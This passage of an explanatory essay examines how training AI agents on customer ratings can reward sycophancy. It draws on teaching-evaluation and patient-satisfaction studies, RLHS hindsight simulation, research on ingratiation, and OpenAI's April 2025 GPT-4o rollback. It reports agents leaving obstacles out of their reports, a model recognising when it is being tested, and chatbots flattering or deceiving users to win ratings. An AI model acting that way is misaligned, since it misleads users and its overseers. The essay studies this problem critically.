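That summary gives no reason for the increase in omissions and does not connect them to customer ratings. OpenAI found that added instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions, so the models can often report an obstacle when instructed to. The tests may still understate the problem in ordinary use, because GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested. Mowshowitz expects such evaluations to become more misleading over time.

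## Ratings given before the results are known

Even a customer who sees everything an agent did may rate the work too early. A programmer can accept a patch today that nobody will be able to maintain next year, and someone who takes investment advice may wait a decade to learn whether it was good. The customer then has to guess how things will turn out, and the rating includes that guess:

$$\text{early rating} = u_{\text{now}} + \hat{u}_{\text{later}}, \qquad \text{true value} = u_{\text{now}} + u_{\text{later}},$$

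where *u* is what the customer gains or loses and the hat marks the customer's expectation.

Suppose a coding agent can fix a bug in two ways. A quick patch is worth 4 points to the programmer today but loses 3 later because of repairs. A thorough fix requires an hour of tedious questions, so it is worth only 2 points today, but it saves 2 later. The thorough fix is better overall, with a total of 4 points to the patch's 1. A programmer who doesn't think ahead rates the patch 4 and the thorough fix 2. If the agent also calls the patch robust and the programmer expects to gain a point from it later, the patch's rating rises to 5. Training on early ratings therefore rewards the agent for making the work pleasant and for raising the programmer's expectations.

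### Student evaluations and later courses

Universities usually ask students to rate their professors before the final grades are out, and can then follow the same students through later courses. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, used the records of 10,534 students at the United States Air Force Academy. The academy requires about 30 courses and assigns students to professors at random. Professors teaching the same course use the same syllabus and exam. In mathematics, each professor grades a particular question for every student in the course, so a generous professor can do little to raise the marks of their own class. Carrell and West estimated how much each introductory calculus professor contributed to students' results in that course and in later compulsory ones, such as physics and aeronautics.

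Without random assignment, the comparison could easily reflect differences between the students. If ambitious students seek out a demanding professor, they will probably do well later whoever taught them. Students with a bad professor might also drop the subject, and their later grades would then be missing. This is less of a problem at the academy, where even future humanities graduates must take Calculus II and six engineering courses. Carrell and West also checked whether later professors appeared to affect grades that students had already earned. Such an effect is impossible, so finding one would have shown that the assignment was not random, but they found practically none.

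Students of professors with better evaluations did better in the calculus course and worse afterwards. One extra point on the question about how effectively the professor had helped students learn was associated with a 0.54 standard deviation higher contribution to current results and a 0.45 standard deviation lower contribution to later results. The other five reported questions showed the same pattern, although for three of the six the link with later results was significant only at the 10% level. The professor who ranked last for later results ranked sixth in the student evaluations.

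A professor one standard deviation better than average raised students' results by only about 5% of a standard deviation, in the current course or in later ones. Carrell and West also conclude, on weak evidence, that professors who excel at raising current results harm later ones. The professors' ranks on the two measures correlate at −0.68, but those ranks come from estimates that the statistical model has adjusted. The correlation calculated from the model's own variances and covariance is only about −0.15, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The comparison with student evaluations used the same adjusted estimates, so it may be overstated too.

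The academy's professors see the exam in advance, so some may teach mainly what it covers. This would fit the finding that students of professors with more than three years' experience did worse in the current course and better in later ones. But students who got a poor grade in calculus may also have worked harder afterwards to make up for it, in which case their professor doesn't deserve credit for their later results.

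*Evaluating students' evaluations of professors* (Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari, 2014) found a similar result at Bocconi University in Italy, which also used random assignment. Teachers whose students did better in later courses tended to receive worse evaluations. A 2011 working paper by Braga and colleagues had estimated the gap in later performance between students of the best and worst teachers at about 43% of a standard deviation, a substantial difference that the evaluations failed to reflect.

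Most other research compares ratings with the final exam of the same course. A 1981 analysis found a correlation of 0.43 between how highly a class rated its instructor and how well it did on the exam, and universities have relied on it ever since. *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness* (Uttl, White and Gonzalez, 2017) pooled 97 such studies and traced the figure to small samples. Most of the studies covered ten classes or fewer. With eight classes, a correlation has to exceed about 0.7 to be statistically significant, so if journals prefer significant results, the small studies they publish will report large correlations.

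After Uttl and colleagues corrected for this, the correlation fell to 0.12. Almost none of the studies had assigned students at random, but 34 controlled for students' earlier knowledge or ability, and in those the corrected correlation was −0.06 (confidence interval −0.17 to 0.07). Ratings therefore poorly predicted even the results of an exam a few weeks away. The evidence that higher ratings go with worse later learning is more limited, since it comes mainly from two universities, but the studies there were better designed.

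### Satisfied patients

Medicine has a similar problem. Patients may not know for years whether a treatment was wise, though they can tell at once whether the doctor was kind. Medicare, the American health programme, pays hospitals bonuses for high scores from patients. *Should Health Care Providers be Accountable for Patients' Care Experiences?* (Anhang Price, Elliott and colleagues) reports that concern about the fairness and relevance of these scores has grown along with the money tied to them.

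Fenton, Jerant and colleagues (2012), in *The Cost of Satisfaction*, measured the satisfaction of 51,946 adults in a national survey and compared the most satisfied quarter with the least satisfied quarter. The next year, the most satisfied patients spent 8.8% more on health care in total and 9.1% more on prescription drugs, and their odds of a hospital admission were 12% higher. The researchers also tracked deaths among 36,428 of the patients for an average of almost four years. The most satisfied had a 26% higher risk of dying (confidence interval 5% to 53%).

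Fenton and colleagues suggest that patients often ask for tests and drugs that do them little good, and that doctors who agree to these requests get better ratings but expose patients to the risks of treatment. They cite research in which doctors whose pay depended more on patient satisfaction were more likely to order scans for acute back pain.

Nobody randomly assigned patients to be satisfied, so the link between satisfaction and death could be due to confounding, in which a third factor affects both. Illness is an obvious candidate. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 frail and 1,000 healthy patients, the frail ones see their doctors more often and grow attached to them, so 70% are satisfied, compared with 40% of the healthy. Over the next few years, 10% of the frail and 2% of the healthy die, regardless of what they thought of their doctors. Of the 1,100 satisfied patients, 78 die (7.1%),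 and of the 900 dissatisfied ones, 42 die (4.7%). Satisfied patients die about one and a half times as often, although satisfaction has no effect on their risk of death.

Fenton and colleagues tried to account for this by adjusting for age, income, insurance, chronic diseases, self-rated health and earlier use of care. When they left out patients who had three or more chronic diseases and rated their own health as poor, the extra risk of death rose from 26% to 44%. That counts against the simplest version of the objection, but a survey can't record every difference in how ill people are. The effect is also suspiciously large. Medical care can prevent only some deaths, so a 26% difference in all deaths would require a much larger difference in the preventable ones. The link with spending is easier to believe than the link with mortality.

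Other studies link higher satisfaction to better results. *Elements of patient satisfaction*, a review, cites work by Boulding and colleagues in which patients satisfied with their hospital care and discharge planning were less likely to be readmitted within 30 days. *Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings* reports that major surgery at highly rated hospitals cost Medicare $2,698 less per patient over 30 days, after adjustment for risk, mainly because patients needed less care after leaving hospital. These studies aren't randomised either, and a well-run hospital may both perform surgery well and treat patients courteously, without one causing the other.

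The questions also differed, which may explain part of the disagreement. In Fenton's survey, patients reported how often over a year their doctors had listened, explained things clearly, shown respect and spent enough time with them, and then gave an overall mark from 0 to 10. Discharge planning is a specific event that patients witness, and it plausibly affects whether they have to return to hospital. Questions about something specific, recent and relevant to the outcome probably work better than questions about general satisfaction. A shop, for example, could ask its refund customers whether the agent told them when the money would arrive.

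Developers of AI agents also have an advantage over hospitals because they can assign customers to versions of an agent at random and check what happened months later. If they only compare highly rated conversations with poorly rated ones, they will have the same difficulty as Fenton, since customers with easy problems tend to give better ratings and get better results.

### Letting the evaluator see the consequences

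OpenAI has said that it gave short-term feedback too much weight in an update that made ChatGPT sycophantic. Waiting for real consequences takes time, so in *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) proposed simulating them. In their main experiment, a chatbot advises a shopper choosing between three products. Only the chatbot can see a table of the products' features. After the conversation, the shopper buys one of the products or nothing. A world model, which predicts what happens next, then reveals whether the purchase meets the shopper's requirement. The evaluator judges the service only after seeing this outcome.

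With *s* for the facts about the world and *U*(*s*) for the value of the shopper's decision given those facts, the two kinds of feedback estimate

$$V_{\text{early}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}\,[U(s)], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\,[U(s)].$$

*b* is what the shopper believes after the conversation, and *P* is what the world model predicts. The chatbot can raise the early value by changing *b*, for example by claiming that a television has a sharper screen than it does. It can't change *P* this way, because the world model doesn't use the conversation to determine the facts. Good advice still raises the score, because it affects which product the shopper buys.

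Liang and colleagues also calculated how far ahead the evaluator must see. If each later step counts γ times as much as the one before and the value of a step lies between 0 and 1, then a comparison that stops after *N* steps misjudges the true difference between two policies by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}}{1-\gamma}.$$

With γ = 0.9, the total possible value is 10. The error can be as large as 9 if the evaluator sees no further steps, 1.1 after 20 steps, and 0.05 after 50. The guarantee assumes that the outcomes shown are the true ones.

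In the experiments, a language model with 70 billion weights, Llama-3.1-70B, played both the evaluator and the world model. It compared pairs of shopping conversations, and 10,000 of these comparisons served to train each chatbot, either with DPO or with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a reward model. The true value of a decision was −1 if the product lacked what the shopper needed and 0 if the shopper bought nothing. For a suitable product, it was the cheapest suitable price divided by the price paid. For the chatbot based on Llama-2-7B, the averages on the test set were as follows:

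| Training | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True value (−1 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Training on immediate feedback produced nearly perfect satisfaction but advice far worse than none. Training with hindsight undid most of that harm, but its score of 0.18 is still only a little better than buying nothing. The effects also extended beyond shopping. On a set of tests for made-up facts, a slightly newer model, Llama-3-8B, scored 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback and 0.50 after training with hindsight.

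Liang and colleagues then tried two versions of that newer model on 200 people. Each person chatted with one version, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again.

| | Immediate feedback | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
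| True value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

The two versions got almost identical ratings before the outcome was known, so a company comparing them on satisfaction at the end of the chat would have seen no reason to prefer either. This is good evidence that early ratings can miss a large difference in the quality of advice, although the participants weren't spending their own money and chose from prepared questions and answers.

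Hindsight can't correct a fault that the outcome doesn't reveal. In one example, a shopper wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended one for $950 and said it was the only suitable one, although another suitable model cost $770. The shopper learned that the racks were adjustable but not that a cheaper choice existed. Liang and colleagues call this partial hindsight. They also tested a version in which the shopper gets full information about every product, which few real customers have.

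### Dependence on the simulation

The shopping task is easy to simulate because the important fact is already in a table, but accuracy still mattered a little. When Llama-2-7B acted as its own world model in place of the model ten times its size, the true value after PPO fell from 0.18 to 0.12. Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the simulation do limited harm because they don't depend on what the chatbot says, and so don't reward it for distorting the facts. This holds for deception, but a consistent error can still teach bad advice. If the simulation always predicts that cheap kettles will last, training will favour a chatbot that honestly recommends them. Liang and colleagues expect harder cases, with long chains of cause and effect, to need simulations that adapt to the situation.

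Simulating even the customer alone is hard. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) gives simulated users a hidden opinion of the assistant. Users trained with only a hidden rating gave the most accurate feedback but behaved least like real people. Adding hidden thoughts and comments made them more lifelike but made their feedback somewhat less accurate. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) describes a way to check simulated users against real ones. Several models replay a real conversation with a simulated user, a judge notes where the user's behaviour departs from the original, and another model revises the user's description. This can make the simulated conversation more faithful, but the original usually contains no information about what happened to the person months later.

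A longer simulation doesn't help if it predicts the wrong thing. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) tests its simulated users over ten rounds of recommendations. When the researchers change a user's old five-star ratings to one star, the model sensibly predicts much less interest in similar items. But it predicts engagement, so the total over ten rounds is a sum of ten early reactions and doesn't measure whether the recommendations did the user any good.

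A simulated business avoids some of these problems because its results are sums of money. In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026), an agent runs a small company where decisions about stock affect later results. For training, the researchers restore the company to a saved morning between day 60 and day 85 and let the agent continue from there four times, each time with the same history and the same future luck. Any difference in the later results must come from the agent's decisions. This comparison is possible only in simulation, because real customers can't repeat the same morning.

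### The costs of waiting

A developer who prefers real outcomes to simulated ones gets fewer ratings. If 7% of customers rate an agent the same day and a fifth as many answer a survey six months later, the response rate drops to 1.4%. The customers who left because of bad advice are probably the hardest to reach.

A small number of late ratings can still be worth more than any number of early ones. Suppose early ratings flatter one of two versions by 0.3 stars, an error that no amount of data will shrink. Late ratings have no such bias, but months of other events have coloured them, so their standard deviation is 1.5 stars. The typical error of a comparison with *n* late ratings per version is

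$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 1.5^2}{n}},$$

which falls to 0.3 when *n* is 50. At a response rate of 1.4%, that takes about 3,600 customers per version. This is affordable for a choice between two versions, but training has to judge thousands of separate behaviours, and few companies will collect 50 late ratings for each.

Late ratings also make it harder to tell which steps led to the result. An agent may have taken 80 steps on a project that succeeded half a year later, and some of them were probably mistakes. *RELACE* (2026) proposes a way to divide the credit among steps. Once the outcome is known, the training program adds it to the information the agent had at each step, and a frozen copy of the model recalculates how probable the agent's action was. For example, if skipping a check becomes much more probable given that a refund later failed, the skipped check probably had something to do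 with the failure. The outcome is used only in training, so the agent doesn't need it while working. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) makes a related comparison between the current policy and one informed by the outcome, and reports more stable training on long tasks. Both methods depend on the model's own estimates of which actions lead to which outcomes, and neither can separate the effects of the agent's work from those of a recession or a change of supplier in the meantime.

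By the time a late rating arrives, the developer may have replaced the model that was rated. The rating still shows how well the old behaviour worked, but the new model may act differently. A standard correction weights each old episode by how much more or less likely the new model is to take the same actions, and over a long task these weights become extreme. If the new model is 10% more likely to take each of 50 steps, the old episode is given 117 times its original weight. Cursor expects its feedback loops to grow longer, which will make this problem more common. This makes late ratings more useful for checking whether early ones can be trusted than as a direct reward, because a developer can compare the two for the same old conversations without rerunning the old model.

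## From ingratiation to sycophancy

An employee who wants a better rating can do better work or try to make the manager like them, which psychologists call ingratiation. Language models show a similar behaviour called sycophancy, where they say what pleases the user at the expense of what is true or useful. Decades of research on people give reasons to expect sycophancy in models trained on customers' ratings, and experiments on models can now test whether it occurs.

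### The forms of ingratiation

In the classic account, a 1964 book, the psychologist Edward Jones defined ingratiation as strategic behaviour illicitly designed to make a particular person find one's personal qualities attractive. One form is opinion conformity, or voicing views the other person already holds. Another is praising the person, which Jones called other-enhancement. People also ingratiate themselves by doing favours or presenting themselves in a good light. JoVE, a publisher of science videos, adds supplication, in which someone appears needy to get help.

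A support agent can do most of this in one reply. It can agree that the courier is to blame, praise the customer's patience, waive a fee and describe its own search as thorough.

Whether an act counts as ingratiation depends on its motive. In Vonk's encyclopedia entry *Ingratiation*, someone who helps a friend study is ingratiating only if they hope to get something in return, such as the use of the friend's car. By this definition, a model without such a purpose can't ingratiate itself, though it can still learn to flatter. Vonk adds that people often ingratiate themselves without knowing it.

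### How well ingratiation works

Gordon (1996), in *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations*, pooled the existing research and found that ingratiation had a small positive effect on performance evaluations and a significantly larger one on liking. The effect depended on the tactic, on how obvious the ingratiation was, and on whether it was aimed at a superior, an equal or a subordinate. It was much larger in laboratories than in the field, where the average was negative, but the setting no longer made a significant difference once the analysis controlled for how obvious the ingratiation was.

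Higgins, Judge and Ferris pooled later research in 2003 and found that ingratiation correlated with work outcomes such as performance ratings at 0.33 in laboratory studies and 0.21 in field studies. The field correlation means that ingratiation accounts for only about 4% of the variance in outcomes. Even that may overstate its effect, since employees may be friendlier to managers who already think well of them.

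Wayne and Liden's 1995 study followed new pairs of supervisors and subordinates, which helps show the order of events. After six weeks, they measured the subordinates' efforts to make a good impression and how much the supervisors liked the subordinates. They collected performance ratings after six months. The results were consistent with an indirect effect, in which these efforts raised the ratings by making supervisors like the subordinates more and see them as more similar to themselves. This resembles the halo effect, but here the worker deliberately creates the overall impression.

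Strangers may respond more to self-promotion than to flattery. In structured job interviews, Levashina and colleagues (2014) found that self-promotion correlated with ratings at 0.26, compared with 0.13 for tactics focused on the interviewer. Most customers are strangers to a support agent, so an agent that praises its own work may get higher ratings than one that compliments the customer.

Ingratiation backfires when people see through it. Vonk explains that observers do so quickly, especially when someone flatters a person with more power, while the person being flattered enjoys the praise and has little reason to examine it. Vonk's 1998 study of "the slime effect" concerned the suspicion and dislike that ingratiating behaviour towards superiors provokes. According to JoVE, skilled ingratiators avoid suspicion by disagreeing on minor points and keeping their praise specific. They praise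 qualities the other person hopes to have but feels unsure about.

Flattery can work on customers even when they see through it. Medical Economics describes an experiment in which 55 students read a letter from a shop that flattered them with an obvious motive. They still rated the shop higher, both when they had little time to think and a few days later. The effect was stronger among students who had been criticising themselves. According to the study's abstract, quoted in the blog post *Does insincere flattery work?*, a favourable first reaction persists alongside the conscious decision to discount the praise and has more influence on what follows. The sample was small, but an AI agent's situation is more like that of a shop writing to its customers than that of an office.

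### The economics of yes-men

People can have reasons to agree with a superior besides wanting to be liked. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that an employee can benefit from agreeing even if the superior has no vanity and wants only the truth. The blog post *Why Yes Men* outlines the model. A boss needs to know some number, such as the best setting for a machine, and has a rough estimate of it. An employee can work to get a better estimate. If nobody will ever learn the true number, the boss can judge the employee's answer only by how close it comes to the boss's own estimate.

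A simplified version shows where the distortion comes from. Let the worker's own evidence point to *W*, with an error of variance *v*_W. The boss's opinion is the truth plus an error of variance *v*_B. The worker also has a hint *H* about that opinion, which is off by an error of variance *v*_H. If pay falls with the squared distance between the worker's report and the boss's opinion, the best-paid report is the worker's best guess of what the boss thinks. With independent, normally distributed errors and no other information, that report is

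$$R_{\text{paid}} = \frac{v_H\,W + (v_W + v_B)\,H}{v_W + v_B + v_H}.$$

The best honest estimate of the truth also gives the hint some weight, because the boss knows something:

$$R_{\text{honest}} = \frac{(v_B + v_H)\,W + v_W\,H}{v_W + v_B + v_H}.$$

The two weights on the hint differ by *v*_B divided by the sum of all three variances, so the worker should distort the report more to match the boss's opinion when that opinion is less reliable.

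For example, a customer asks an agent how long a software project will take. The agent's evidence points to 20 days, with a variance of 4. The customer expects 10 days, and such expectations have a variance of 36. A vague hint has a variance of 40.

| What the agent knows of the customer's view | Honest estimate | Estimate that earns the best rating |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 days | 20 days |
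| A vague hint of 10 days | 19.5 days | 15 days |
| Exactly 10 days | 19 days | 10 days |

An agent that knows nothing of the customer's view earns the best rating by being honest. If it knows the view exactly, its own evidence no longer affects the rating, so it gains nothing by collecting any. Prendergast concludes that firms may do best to give up incentive pay to keep workers honest, though they lose the extra effort it would have produced.

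The model depends on nobody finding out how long the project actually takes. If the rating were later based on the actual length, the honest estimate would be rated higher on average. Unlike the boss in the model, many customers know they are guessing and ask an agent because they want to be corrected.

### Predictions for AI

If customers reward models as people reward one another, several things should follow:

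- Customers should rate agreement above correction and fail to notice that they are doing so.
- People judging someone else's conversation should reward agreement less than the person who took part in it.
- Customers should reward agreement more on questions where they have little besides their own opinion to check an answer against.
- Models should agree more when they know more about the customer.
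- Ratings should favour subtle flattery and punish the obvious kind.

### How people rate agreeable models

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues made human feedback central to the explanation of sycophancy. They found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested, and that people and reward models often preferred well-written sycophantic answers. Those assistants are now long out of date, but many later papers have repeated the explanation.

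Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of agreeable models on their users in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first tested 11 models and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum, all by writers the community had judged to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

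The figures for ordinary advice are incomplete because Cheng and colleagues counted only answers that clearly endorsed or rejected what the user had done. For a typical model, this left 885 of 3,027 questions. The Reddit figure doesn't have this problem because the models had to give a verdict.

In three experiments, 2,405 participants either imagined being in a dispute or discussed one from their own lives with a chatbot. The 800 who discussed real disputes chatted for eight rounds. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025, preprint) made two versions of this chatbot by instructing GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as either reasonable and morally acceptable or unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

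People who talked to the agreeable version rated its answers 0.46 points higher on a seven-point scale, trusted it more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. Yet they became about 25% more convinced that they were in the right, and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects on judgment were larger in the imagined disputes, where participants also wrote a letter to the other person. About 75% of those who had read a critical answer apologised or admitted fault in the letter, compared with 50% of those who had read an agreeable one.

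Participants seemed not to notice the flattery, describing the agreeable chatbot as "objective" or "fair" about as often as the critical one. In one of the experiments, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the answer and others that an AI had. Participants rated the supposed AI lower and trusted it less, but its agreement influenced them just as much. Labeling advice as AI-generated is therefore unlikely to protect people from this influence.

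The ratings fit the prediction that people reward agreement without noticing, but the comparison was extreme. One chatbot approved of the user and the other condemned them, with no balanced version. People may dislike condemnation more than they enjoy flattery, so the 0.46 points probably overstate what a developer would lose by making a model merely candid. Disputes also invite people to take sides in a way that most agent tasks don't. For example, a customer waiting for a refund may enjoy sympathy but still wants the refund.

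### Which agreement people prefer

Customers are often right, so agreeing with them isn't always a fault. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore separated appropriate from inappropriate agreement. They took three public datasets of people's choices between answers and had a language model judge whether the user's claim was valid and how far each answer endorsed it. The model's judgments matched people's on about 92% of 398 test examples.

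The measure for each collection is how often people chose the more agreeable answer minus how often they chose the less agreeable one. In Chatbot Arena, users vote on answers to their own questions. In HH-RLHF, paid workers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request. In Community Alignment, annotators from five countries compared answers for a project to study differing values.

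| User's claim | Chatbot Arena | HH-RLHF | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +8.6% | +10.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid, factual | +14.2% | +14.5% | +4.1% |
| Contested, factual | +7.8% | +9.8% | +1.1% |
| Contested, moral | +19.6% | +14.7% | +3.3% |
| Invalid, moral | +23.4% | +3.4% | −2.3% |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and in every collection the two answers most often agreed with the user equally. Much of the preference also concerned valid claims, where agreement is right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these data are evidence against the simple explanation that people generally teach models to flatter. Training on a justified preference could still do harm, because a model rewarded for agreeing with valid claims may learn to agree with invalid ones too.

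The table does support two of the predictions. In all three collections, people rewarded agreement on contested claims more when the question was moral than when it was factual. Moral questions seldom have an answer that people can check. When the user's moral claim was wrong, the preference for agreement was strongest among real users, weak among workers imagining themselves as the user, and reversed among the annotators in Community Alignment. Vonk's distinction between flattered people and onlookers would predict this pattern.

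The second of these results is suggestive at best. The three collections differ in their questions, models and instructions, and their order is different in the overall results, where HH-RLHF shows the largest preference. Still, the result is a warning for developers who replace annotators with customers, because on invalid moral claims the customers' choices would push a model in the wrong direction, while the annotators' choices would push it slightly in the right one.

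### When a model knows the customer

Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models the same questions with and without information about the person asking. Placing a matching profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. This is the direction the yes-men model predicts for knowledge of the customer, and it matters for assistants that remember their users.

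But a conversation that revealed a different person's character also raised inappropriate agreement, while long analytical text slightly lowered it. Knowledge of the customer's own views therefore can't fully explain the increase. Models may also agree more because personal conversation leads them to respond more sociably. Training could teach models to exploit the same information much further by learning which users respond to manipulation, which is a separate danger from agreeing with everybody.

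A developer's own idea of good service can add to the problem. In another experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with an automated judge whose instructions emphasised values such as empathy, supportiveness and social harmony. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 points higher than with instructions that played down the same values. A company that grades its agent on empathy may therefore encourage the same behaviour. However, the researchers had searched for 20 values likely to have this effect, and values chosen at random increased agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

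Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher reached a similar result in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026). A halo from warmth would hide inaccurate work in customers' scores, and training for warmth can also make the work less accurate.

### Sycophancy before any ratings

If sycophancy came mainly from customers' ratings, it should appear when training on preferences begins. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested this on three open models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. The first copy, the base model, has only learned to predict text. Developers then fine-tune it on example answers, train it on preferences between answers, and sometimes add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

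Yang and colleagues used three tests. SycEval counts how often a model drops a correct answer when the user objects. A set of opinion questions by Perez and colleagues counts how often a model sides with a user who has just described their beliefs. ELEPHANT measures social sycophancy in advice, such as comforting users instead of guiding them or accepting a doubtful premise. Averaged over the three models, the scores were as follows:

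| Test | Base model | After example answers | After preferences | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping correct answers | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Siding with the user's opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Social sycophancy | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Most of the sycophancy existed before preference training, which raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. In one model, OLMo 3, agreement with users' opinions rose from 82% to 94% in the later stage of training. Customers' preferences can't easily explain that increase, because that stage rewarded checkable answers.

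This is good evidence that preferences don't cause all sycophancy, but weaker evidence that customers' ratings are safe. The three models have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, and none learned from the reactions of live customers. Also, if a company starts training on customers' ratings with a model that is already fairly sycophantic, customers will see plenty of flattery they can approve of.

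Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) disagree with Yang about the base models. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, they tested 13 versions of models from five families and found that base models seldom gave up a stated answer when the user objected, whereas every model with further training did. In Yang's tests, base models gave up their answers more often than the finished models. The teams used different questions and methods, and base models are hard to test because they tend to continue the text instead of replying. Yao and colleagues also measured separately how firmly a model held its answer and how far the user moved it. When the user named an alternative, most of the finished models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

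### Measuring sycophancy in 2026

Disagreements of this size are common in the field because a sycophancy score depends heavily on how researchers word their prompts. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of SycEval, cites earlier work in which a bare "are you sure?" changed a model's answer in 46% of cases, averaged across ten models and seven tasks. It also cites research in which the score changed substantially when the user's view was phrased as a question rather than a statement. *SyPS* (2026) measures this sensitivity to wording directly by testing nine open models on several phrasings of the same items.

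The definition has widened too. Early tests looked mainly for agreement with a wrong fact or a political opinion. *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) evaluates whether models flip their answers, validate the user's feelings, avoid giving clear guidance and accept the user's framing. *Pander Score* (2026) proposes a continuous measure instead of a yes-or-no verdict. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another, as Yang's results show, so a claim that a model is "less sycophantic" means little without the name of the test.

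Automated judges do most of the scoring, and *Are You Sure You're Sure?* notes that researchers typically haven't checked them against people's perception of sycophancy. Bhattacharjee's team did check its judge, but had trouble writing questions that were each meant to apply one kind of pressure, such as flattery or hostility. Two other models read a sample of these questions and agreed that the intended pressure was the dominant one in only 23.3% of them. Researchers can now measure inappropriate agreement fairly well, but still have trouble identifying what provoked it.

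The larger gap for agents is that most of these tests use questions, opinions and personal advice. They don't measure whether an agent skips a tedious check because the customer seems impatient, or approves a refund because the customer insists.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a commercial product began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

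OpenAI trained its models on several reward signals at once, including whether answers were correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy because it sometimes favours agreeable answers.

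OpenAI named other causes besides the ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed to the sycophancy in combination with the others. In some cases, the model's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, although OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

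Simple arithmetic shows how harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. OpenAI published no weights, so these numbers are invented. If flattery loses 1 point on the primary signal and gains 2 on the thumbs signal, and the thumbs signal has a share *w* of the total weight, then flattery changes the reward by

$$-(1-w) + 2w = 3w - 1.$$

At a share of 20%, flattery loses 0.4 points. If a change raises the share to 30%, flattery still loses 0.1 points, so a developer who tests that change alone sees no problem. A second change of the same size raises the share to 40%. Flattery now gains 0.2 points, so training will increase it.

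Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations found no serious problems, but none of those used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. Users also seemed to like the new version in A/B tests, which give a small share of users the new version and compare the results. These tests relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so they measured much the same thing as the reward and were unlikely to reveal a fault in the thumbs signal.

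Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly call it sycophantic, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the positive numbers. It released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous".

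OpenAI promised to treat problems of behaviour and personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers' impressions, run a trial phase with volunteers, and explain more clearly what each update changes. It planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight in training. In its first statement, OpenAI also promised more personalisation, which looks riskier given Bhattacharjee's later results. Letting users choose a blunt personality may reduce flattery, but giving the model a profile of each user tends to increase inappropriate agreement.

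The incident only partly fits the research on ingratiation. Expert testers were closer to onlookers than to recipients of praise, so it makes sense that they sensed a problem that didn't show up in users' ratings. But if users gave obvious flattery lower ratings, the A/B tests should have revealed a problem with a version whose fault was plain within days of its release. Perhaps people can recognize flattery as insincere and still reward it, as with the students and the shop.

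OpenAI's account is limited evidence about cause, because several things changed at once and the company published no measurements that would separate their effects. Meta had meanwhile run an experiment that varied only the weight given to users' approval in training.

### Training on hearts at Meta

The Meta AI chatbot lets users press and hold a message to leave a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* explains that the team chose this signal over thumbs because hearts have a clear meaning and because people who left more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. A rise of ten percentage points in the share of messages with a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of returning, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. People who enjoy a chatbot are probably more likely both to leave hearts and to return, so this doesn't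 mean that hearts bring people back.

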